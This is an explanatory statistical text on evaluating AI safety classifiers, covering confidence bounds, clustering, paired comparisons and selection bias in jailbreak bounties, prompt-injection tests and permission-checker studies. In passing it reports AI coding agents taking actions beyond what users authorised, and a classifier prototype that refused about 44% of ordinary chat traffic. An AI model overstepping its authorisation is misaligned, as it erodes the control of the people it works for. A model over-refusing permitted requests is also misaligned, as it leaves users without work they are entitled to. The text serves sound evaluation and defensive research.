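Evaluators can also calculate the sample size from the claim they want to make. To support an error rate "below 1%" with 95% one-sided confidence, they need enough examples that a classifier with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. This requires 299 examples, since 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it. Supporting "below 0.1%" requires 2,995 examples.

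If the plan allows one error, the calculation adds the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none, and the required sample size rises by 58%.

| Errors allowed | Examples for "below 1%" | Examples for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Few public test sets are large enough for the stricter claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight sets of harmful prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, so zero harmful outputs would give a bound of 0.14%. The paper also calculates that a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful output on a set of 313 prompts, which would wrongly suggest that it is safe.

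Evaluators must fix the number of allowed errors in advance. Suppose they test 299 examples, see one error, and extend the test to 473, hoping to see no more. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated control policies, recommends collecting more data only while certification still looks feasible. That can save effort, but the ordinary bound is slightly too favourable for a test extended this way. Evaluators need a bound designed for repeated looks at the data. In the same paper's example of a goal that needs fewer trials, 45 error-free trials are enough to support "below 5%" at 90% confidence.

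### What the zero counts

A reported error rate of 0% does not by itself establish that there were no errors. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure needs a denominator and a rounding rule. For example, four errors in 10,000 trials would appear as 0.0% in a table with one decimal place.

The unit of counting also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first paper on its constitutional classifiers, describes a contest in which invited testers tried to break a protected model. The classifiers learned from synthetic examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Testers sought answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a universal jailbreak, a single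 approach that works on nearly all such questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

The one-sided bound is 2.6% of reports, based on 113 reports, or 1.6% of participants, based on an estimated 183 active participants. Based on an estimated 4,720 hours of work, it is 0.6 successes per thousand hours, or 0.9 if the true number of hours was at the low end of the paper's interval. These bounds describe different risks, and none of them gives the chance that a determined attacker with unlimited time would succeed.

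The count of zero also depends on excluding one report that appeared to answer all ten questions. Investigators traced its success to a fault in the deployment, not the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable when assessing the classifiers alone, but for the whole system as deployed, the count is one and the one-sided bound rises by more than half. The prototype's robustness also had a large drawback, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

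Medical researchers face similar difficulties with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Many artificial examples can make a bound on an error rate look stronger than it is. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tested the message filter of enclawed-oss, a program for running agents. The filter flagged none of 10,000 harmless messages in each category, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.038%. But the messages came from templates with only hundreds of variants per category. If 300 variants produced all 10,000 messages, the bound for a new variant would be about 1%. Metere therefore presents the result as evidence that the filter covers the patterns it was designed for,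 and tests generalisation separately. The bound also applies only to the filter on its own. A version with an added activity monitor flagged at least 8,472 of the 10,000 harmless messages in every category, because the test sent about 250 messages a second.

### Why the number of errors matters most

When errors are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A nonzero count of k errors therefore has a standard error of about √k and a relative standard error of about 1/√k, regardless of the number of trials. Ten errors in 10,000 trials and ten errors in 10 million give very different rates, but both rates have the same relative uncertainty.

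An exact 95% interval for the expected count comes from the chi-squared distribution:

lower limit = half the 2.5% quantile with 2k degrees of freedom

upper limit = half the 97.5% quantile with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom

Dividing both limits by the number of trials gives an interval for the rate. The lower limit is 0 when k is 0.

| Errors observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Interval relative to the observed count |
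|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.03 to 5.6 times |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.12 to 3.6 times |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.48 to 1.8 times |
| 40 | 28.6 to 54.5 | 0.71 to 1.4 times |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.2 times |

The number of benign examples limits how well a benchmark can measure performance at a very low false-alarm rate. Jacob and colleagues tested their detector on about 24,000 examples and found that its recall fell from 94.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 47.5% at 0.05%. Even if every example had been benign, 0.05% would have been only 12 false alarms, which gives a 95% Poisson interval of 0.026% to 0.087%. Because many of the examples were attacks, the real interval is wider.

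### Red-team results for four classifier systems

Anthropic's follow-up paper from January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that paid testers found. The testers sought answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high on the rubric as an unguarded model's answer. The discovery rate is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries.

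The last-generation system has separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input. The two-stage cascade sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that uses more compute, and the production-grade system uses the protected model's internal activations for the first check. The paper gives the rates without intervals, so the table adds exact Poisson intervals.

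| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The paper states that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the last-generation system, but its counts give 2.1. Despite hundreds of thousands of queries, the comparison depends on 15 events, only two of which involve the exchange classifier.

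A conditional test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. If both systems had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would fall to the exchange classifier with probability 226/(226 + 695), or 24.5%, its share of the queries. The expected number would be 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is:

0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249

The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.25, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives 0.5. The same method gives a 95% interval of 0.48 to 19 for the ratio of the last-generation system's rate to the exchange classifier's. With ten times as many queries and vulnerabilities for both systems, the interval would be roughly 1.3 to 3.4, which would be good evidence of a difference.

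The other two systems also have lower rates than the last generation, with one-sided p-values of 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the production-grade system. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a one-sided p-value of 0.045 against the last generation. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it is weaker than a p-value of 0.045 would normally provide, because the choice to pool them came after the results were known.

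All these calculations treat queries as independent trials, but the queries are not independent. A tester may refine one idea for hours, over thousands of queries, and then find several related vulnerabilities. Such clustered counts vary more than Poisson counts, so the true intervals are wider and the p-values larger. The next section explains how to estimate an effective sample size for related examples. Doing so here would require the counts for each tester.

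The campaigns also differed in ways that no interval captures:

- The last-generation classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The paper argues that this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.
- For the cascade and the production-grade system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties to reward broader attacks.
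- Testers of those two systems no longer spent credits on queries. If this led them to send more queries for the same amount of effort, the rate per query would fall even with equally strong classifiers.
- The query totals include only users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, a filter meant to exclude people who were not really testing. Who counts as a tester therefore depends partly on the classifier.

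Discovery times are even harder to compare. The only vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find, which the paper describes as the highest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum of 13 discovery times tends to be lower than a single discovery time from the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that such measures depend more on the amount of testing than the discovery rate does, so it relies mainly on the rate.

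No attack got the production-grade system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, but four attacks got the last-generation system to do so. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be a 37% chance that all four successes came against the older one, because testers sent it more queries.

### Refusals of ordinary traffic

Errors on ordinary traffic are easier to count, because even a low rate produces many of them. For the second half of their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers against chemical-weapons requests and ran them on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If they only added refusals, the 95% Wilson interval for the increase is 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. The paper's error bars use the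 normal approximation, which gives 0.21 to 0.55.

For the 2026 system, Anthropic used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. Over a month, the classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not give the number of queries, so nobody outside the company can calculate the confidence interval. It is probably narrow, because 100,000 queries would give 50 refusals and an interval of 0.037% to 0.066%, and a month of production traffic is likely to be far larger.

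Sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%, since a rate of 0.05% would produce only two or three refusals in 5,000 conversations. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 classifiers covered only chemical weapons, protected a different model and ran on traffic from a different period. The 2026 paper's own version of the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic. The production-grade system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that, but 87% lower than 0.38%. The exchange classifier and the cascade had even lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

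Treating all ordinary traffic as benign slightly overstates the false-alarm rate, because some of the refused requests are real attacks. Specialised traffic can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the average. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the 2025 classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

The 2025 paper's main result on attacks has a different weakness, because the test attempts may have influenced the choice of thresholds. The protected model refused more than 95% of 5,681 "held-out" attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. These attempts use variations that do not appear in the pipeline that produced the training data. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues searched for the combination that caught the most attacks in "our jailbreaking dataset" while limiting refusals on two public sets of harmless requests.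 They do not state that they excluded the held-out attempts from this search. If the search included them, they served as a development set for the thresholds, and the 95% may be somewhat optimistic. The Claude.ai figure does not have this problem because the search described in the paper did not use that sample.

### Precision when attacks are rare

For Claude Code auto mode, which caught 83% of real overeager actions and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones, precision depends on how rare overeager actions are. Suppose one action in 10,000 is overeager. Out of a million actions, 100 are then overeager and 999,900 are benign:

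correct flags = 100 × 0.83 = 83

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

precision = 83 / (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2.0%

About 49 of every 50 flags would be false alarms. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.4%.

The false-alarm rate contributes more of the uncertainty in precision than recall does, even though it was measured on 10,000 examples and recall on only 52. When precision is low, it is nearly proportional to recall divided by the false-alarm rate, so its relative error depends on the relative errors of both. For recall, the relative standard error is √(0.17/(52 × 0.83)), or 6.3%. For the false-alarm rate, which depends on about 40 false alarms, it is 1/√40, or 15.8%. Since the two samples are separate, the combined relative error is √(6.3² + 15.8²), or 17.0%.

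| What varies | Precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best estimates) | 2.0% |
| Recall, from 70.3% to 90.6% | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| False-alarm rate, from 0.54% to 0.29% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Both rates, combined 95% interval | 1.5% to 2.8% |
| Frequency of attacks, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% to 17% |

The frequency of attacks matters more than either measured rate, but here it is assumed, not measured. Estimating it from a small sample would help little. If an operator had found one overeager action in 10,000, the Poisson interval for the frequency would run from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, and precision could range from 0.05% to 10%.

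If one action in 10,000 is an attack and recall stays the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0083%, or about 1 in 12,000, for half of all flags to be correct. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% one-sided confidence would take about 36,000 independent benign actions with no false alarms.

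## Repeated runs, related prompts and paired comparisons

The intervals and bounds above assume independent examples. Many evaluations break this assumption because evaluators run the same attack several times or write many versions of an attack from one template. Ten runs of one attack give less information than ten different attacks, because a classifier that catches an attack once will probably catch it again. A classifier that recognises a template will probably catch most of its rewordings, so fifty rewordings may give only as much information as one or two independent attacks.

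### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has k groups of m examples each, or n = km in total. A group could be the runs of one attack or the rewordings of one template. As before, a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, so each score has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between two scores in the same group. (Earlier, r stood for the observed rate.)

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A group has m scores and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of its number of misses is therefore:

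m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the groups are independent of each other, the variance of the total number of misses is k times this. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed miss rate:

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance for n independent examples. The second, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

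effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective size is n when r = 0 and k, the number of groups, when r = 1. For any r above 0, it cannot exceed k/r, however many examples each group contains. If r is 0.5, fifty rewordings of one template count as 1.96 independent attacks, and a thousand would still count as fewer than two.

Even a modest correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. The effect was much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), where each underlying rule produced about 45 maintenance questions, with a correlation near 0.9 and a design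 effect of about 40. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model's accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5.

Evaluators should estimate r separately for attacks and benign examples. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why, using models that judge the same answer repeatedly. An accurate judge accepts most correct answers and few incorrect ones. If the two groups are pooled, this difference looks like correlation between repeated judgments.

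### Intervals for grouped examples

A cluster-robust standard error avoids estimating r. With groups of equal size, it treats the k group rates as the data:

standard error = √( sum of (group rate − overall rate)² / (k(k − 1)) )

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of prompt injections against the model as it operated a computer through the graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was 7.5%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points. Clustering by scenario raises it to 0.54 points, as large as the rate itself. The design effect is therefore about 15, and the effective sample size is below 200.

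Another option is the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws groups at random with replacement, keeps all the examples in each, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) does this for repeated runs of one question and for questions that share a passage. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the examples within each drawn group.

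Both approaches estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test, and the estimate tends to be too low when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated a text classifier with an average success rate of 90%. Each simulated person wrote about 30 texts, and the correlation within a person was about 0.1. With fewer than 20 people, cluster-bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. Anglin obtained accurate results by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² and using the result in the Wilson formula, where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and k is the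 number of groups. This correction reduces the effective sample size by about 12% with 20 groups and by half with five.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found similar failures on real benchmarks. For 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 51% of the time, compared with 85% for cluster-bootstrap intervals. For 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, cluster-bootstrap intervals never contained the true score, because every resample contained the same 40 tasks, so the interval had zero width.

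Like the normal and ordinary bootstrap intervals, cluster-robust and cluster-bootstrap intervals have zero width when a test has no errors, however many groups it has.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a result from repeated runs. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

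With no successes in 720 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.42%. With none in 72, it is 4.1%, but that bound applies to a different question.

The 0.42% bound applies to rerunning these same 72 scenarios. Because the scenarios are fixed and only the runs vary, the 720 attempts can count as independent if each run starts afresh. The bound holds even if some scenarios are more dangerous than others, because for a given average success rate, such differences make 720 straight failures less likely.

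The 4.1% bound applies to new scenarios of the same kind. Keeping only the first run of each scenario leaves 72 trials, which are independent if the scenarios are, so the bound holds however correlated the runs are. With the other nine runs of each scenario included, 4.1% is also the upper bound on the share of new scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

If the correlation were known, the bound for new scenarios could be tighter. The correlation can't be estimated from the 720 failures, but another test in the Opus 5 system card gives a rough idea. Anthropic tested attacks in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, all in just 11 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the same success rate would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios. A correlation near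 0.6 between attempts in the same scenario would explain the difference.

The next table shows how the bound for new scenarios depends on r. One column uses the effective sample size in the zero-error formula. The other uses a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends modelling the dependence this way because the design effect corrects only the variance and an effective sample size is not a real count of trials.

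| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.6 | 112.5 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The 0.6 comes from a different set of attacks on a system without auto mode, so 4.1% remains the safer figure.

The result is also weak evidence of how much auto mode contributes. In the same evaluation, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without it. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. With two successes expected, zero would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

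### Variation between examples and between runs

The variance of an observed miss rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between examples)/k + (variance between runs)/(km)

Here k is the number of distinct examples and m is the number of runs of each. The first part arises because some examples are harder than others, and only more examples can reduce it. The second part arises because a classifier may decide differently about the same example on different runs, and either more examples or more runs can reduce it.

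*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of variation between runs. Yang and colleagues recorded 24 actions in which Claude Code went beyond what the benchmark's reference answers allowed. Claude Code's permission checker approved 13 of them during the original tasks, a miss rate of 54%. When they submitted the same actions to the same checker model again, it approved 10 (42%) in one repetition and 16 (67%) in another.

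At least six decisions must have differed between the last two repetitions. If runs are independent, the number of misses on 24 fixed actions can have a standard deviation of at most 2.4, which happens when every decision is a coin flip. The three counts have a standard deviation of 3.0, which suggests that many decisions were close to coin flips, though three runs are too few to be sure. The checkers of two other coding agents were steadier, with 78, 77 and 77 misses out of 84 for Codex and 28, 25 and 28 out of 35 for Qwen Code.

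The Wilson interval for 13 misses in 24 is 35% to 72%, which includes all three of Claude Code's rates. An interval from one run on randomly chosen examples already allows for variation from both the choice of examples and the run. Comparing two versions of a classifier on the same examples can mislead if the runs aren't repeated. A developer who saw misses fall from 16 to 10 after a change might credit the change, but here that difference arose just from repeating the run. Yang and colleagues reduced the misses much further, from 16 to 2, by adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

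Some of this variation depends on settings. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the same responses repeatedly. At temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, the verdicts stayed the same. A stable verdict can still be wrong, and repeating it ten times gives no more information than getting it once. At higher temperatures, verdicts on borderline responses varied.

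Reports that repeat their runs should therefore give counts of both examples and runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a case that lacks these counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact interval for the share of prompts with harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot calculate the share of all responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

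### Planning how many groups to include

Evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between more groups and more examples per group. Suppose they can run 400 attacks and expect a correlation of 0.5 within a template. Twenty rewordings of each of 20 templates would give an effective sample size of 38, while four rewordings of each of 100 templates would give 160.

But r has to be known in advance. Qiu tested whether r could be estimated from earlier results, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of school mathematics problems. Across repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Qiu estimated r as 0.74 from pilot data on 15 other source questions and predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49. On the held-out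 questions, it grew by a factor of 3.52.

These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and predictions from single splits had errors from −13% to +16%. The simple design effect gave a factor of only 2.77. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template sets used a large share of those available, which made their scores unusually stable. Qiu's more accurate prediction corrected for this.

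Earlier evaluations can also replace a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as accurate. Here r was only 0.037, so grouping had a much smaller effect than in the mathematics test.

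Qiu also used the pilot's r to widen ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For the mathematics tests with few templates, the widened intervals covered a model's average success rate 93% to 98% of the time, even with ten templates, where the cluster bootstrap had failed. The method should also work for safety classifiers, but the values of r may differ because they depend on both the model and the benchmark.

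### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Although grouping makes a single error rate less precise, it can make a comparison between two classifiers more precise. If both classifiers judge the same attacks, the difficulty of each attack affects both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

McNemar's test uses only the examples on which the two classifiers disagree. Let b be the number that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as uneven in the same direction, capped at 1. For large counts, (b − c)²/(b + c) approximately follows a chi-squared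 distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose one classifier misses 20 of 200 attacks and another misses 30. If they judged separate sets, the difference of 5 percentage points would have a standard error of 3.3 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If they judged the same set and shared 19 misses, the first missed one attack that the second caught, and the second missed 11 that the first caught. The exact p-value for this split is 0.006, and the standard error of the difference falls to 1.7 points. With only five shared misses, the split would be 15 to 25 and the p-value would be 0.15. A reader therefore needs the number of shared misses, as well as the two published miss rates, to run this paired test.

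### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic used a paired design to compare auto mode with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the disagreements, so readers can calculate how many commands both the testers and auto mode approved and how many both rejected.

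| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% and the testers blocked 13.6%, a difference of 75.4 percentage points (95% interval 72.7 to 78.1). Only auto mode blocked in 800 of the 1,053 pairs, and only the testers blocked in 6, so McNemar's chi-squared statistic is (800 − 6)²/806, or 782. If the pairs are independent, chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. Pairing barely improved the precision here, because auto mode's decisions and the testers' were almost uncorrelated.

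Anthropic does not state how many distinct commands the study used, which is the main uncertainty. The software developer Simon Willison writes that "Every participant had the same experience", which could mean one shared command or only the same procedure. The 1,053 testers are different people, so the 13.6% can be generalised to similar testers facing these commands. How far the auto mode result generalises depends on the number of commands and the number of sessions in which they appeared. If there was only one command, the 89% describes how often auto mode blocks that command in different sessions and is almost no evidence about other commands.

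If the study had instead used 20 commands equally often, and auto mode's decisions on the same command had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 39. The Wilson interval for auto mode's 89% would then widen from 87%–91% to about 76%–96%. The comparison with people could still be convincing. If there were only six independently chosen commands and auto mode did better on all of them, an exact test treating each command as one observation would give a p-value of 0.03.

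The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure false alarms, which auto mode raised on 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's March test. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the size of the gap depends on session length.

Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can make a paired test's p-values far too small. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a paired test on individual questions gave p-values about a third as large as those from a test that counted each rule once. When the rule was the unit, none of the four closest comparisons among the top models was significant at the 5% level.

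The same issue affects the Trajectory Labs comparison between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of 720 attempts, 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, compared with none against the Claude models in auto mode. Pairing the runs one by one would give 42 disagreements, all in the same direction, and a p-value below one in a trillion. But each scenario was run ten times, so as few as five scenarios could account for all 42 successes. Counting each scenario once would give a p-value of 0.06 if the successes came from five scenarios and 0.002 if they came from ten. Anthropic does not report how many scenarios were involved.

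## How choosing versions and thresholds on one set raises its score

Developers usually test many versions of a classifier on the same attacks and keep the one with the best score. On average, that score is higher than the version would get on new attacks of the same kind, because versions that happen to do well on the test attacks are more likely to be chosen. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs even when every example is independent and correctly labelled.

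### The best of twelve equal versions

Suppose developers test twelve versions on 50 attacks, and each has a true recall of 0.80, so none of their changes affected recall. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. The twelve scores will vary around 0.80, and the developers will report the highest.

Each score is approximately p + SE × Z, where p is the true recall, SE is the standard error and Z follows the standard normal distribution. Since p and SE are the same for every version, the highest score belongs to the version with the highest Z:

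expected winning score ≈ p + κ × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of attacks, and κ is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values, one for each version. For twelve versions κ is 1.63 and the standard error is 0.057, so the expected winning score is 0.80 + 1.63 × 0.057, or 0.892. Exact binomial probabilities give 0.887. With 1,000 attacks the standard error falls to 0.013, and the expected winning score is 0.821.

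| Versions (K) | κ | Expected winning score, 50 attacks | Expected winning score, 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.927 | 0.828 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, K, so the first few comparisons add most of it. A common approximation for κ, √(2 ln K), is accurate only for large K. For four versions, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

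The formula assumes that the versions' scores are independent, but versions of one classifier tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose any two scores have a correlation of ρ. Each version's sampling error then has a part that all versions share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which version wins, and its average is zero. Only the version's own part, with a standard deviation of SE × √(1 − ρ), contributes to the bias:

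bias ≈ κ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

If 60% of the attacks that one version misses also get past any given other version, ρ is 0.5, and the expected winning score on 50 attacks falls from 0.892 to 0.865. If the overlap is 92%, ρ is 0.9 and the expected winning score falls to 0.829.

Real differences between versions also reduce the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula in which the fraction of the winner's lead over the average version that is real equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the true recalls of the twelve versions vary as much as the sampling error does, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The winner's measured lead is then about 13 points on average, and half of it is real. Choosing the winner was a good decision, but its reported score is about 6.5 points too high.

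### Why the usual interval misses the truth

For one version tested on 50 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true recall of 0.80 in 95.1% of tests. It lies entirely above 0.80 only if the version catches at least 46 attacks, which has a probability of 1.85%. But when developers pick the best of twelve independent versions, the interval is too high if any of the twelve catches 46 or more:

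1 − (1 − 0.0185)^12 = 20.1%

The confidence interval around the winner's score therefore contains the true value in about 80% of tests, and when it misses, it almost always overstates the classifier's performance.

A larger set does not solve this problem, because the bias and the interval's width both shrink in proportion to 1/√n and their ratio stays the same. With 1,000 attacks, coverage for the best of twelve versions is about 74%, slightly worse than with 50 attacks, where scores can only move in steps of two points. For the best of 50 versions, it is about 28%. If the versions' scores are correlated with ρ = 0.5, coverage for the best of twelve is about 84%.

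In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) found the same pattern in simulations with 90% intervals. When no candidate was truly better than the others, the interval around the winner contained the true value less than 1% of the time. This rose to 78% when the differences were moderate and 89% when they were large, because the best candidate then nearly always won. In another simulation, only one candidate was better than the others. The ordinary interval contained the true value 94% of the time when that candidate won and never when a different one did.

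*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a medical statistics paper, used a simulation to test a bootstrap interval that ignored the selection step. The interval was accurate for a single candidate, but its coverage fell to 70% for the best of 100 candidates, and larger samples did not restore it.

One remedy is to widen the twelve intervals so that, 95% of the time, all of them contain their true scores. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for whichever version wins. Under the Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 2.87 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. With 50 attacks that is about 16 points instead of 11, and the winner's interval is still centred on the inflated score. Neufeld and colleagues point out that such intervals are too cautious when the best candidate wins and not cautious enough when another does. *A Flexible Defense Against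 the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any correlation between candidates. All these corrections need results for every version considered, and published reports often give only the winner's.

Readers can cause the same bias by picking the top entry from a table of competing systems. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), among language models of equal ability, leaderboard scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

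### Earlier work on tuning and selection

Genetics researchers faced this problem two decades ago, when they had thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data sets of 40 samples and 6,000 random features with no real difference between the two classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. They tuned classifiers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the samples and tests on the rest, and kept the settings with the lowest estimated error. For one kind of classifier, the estimated error of the chosen settings was below 30% on 38% of the data sets. Repeating the whole tuning process inside each round of an outer cross-validation removed nearly all the bias.

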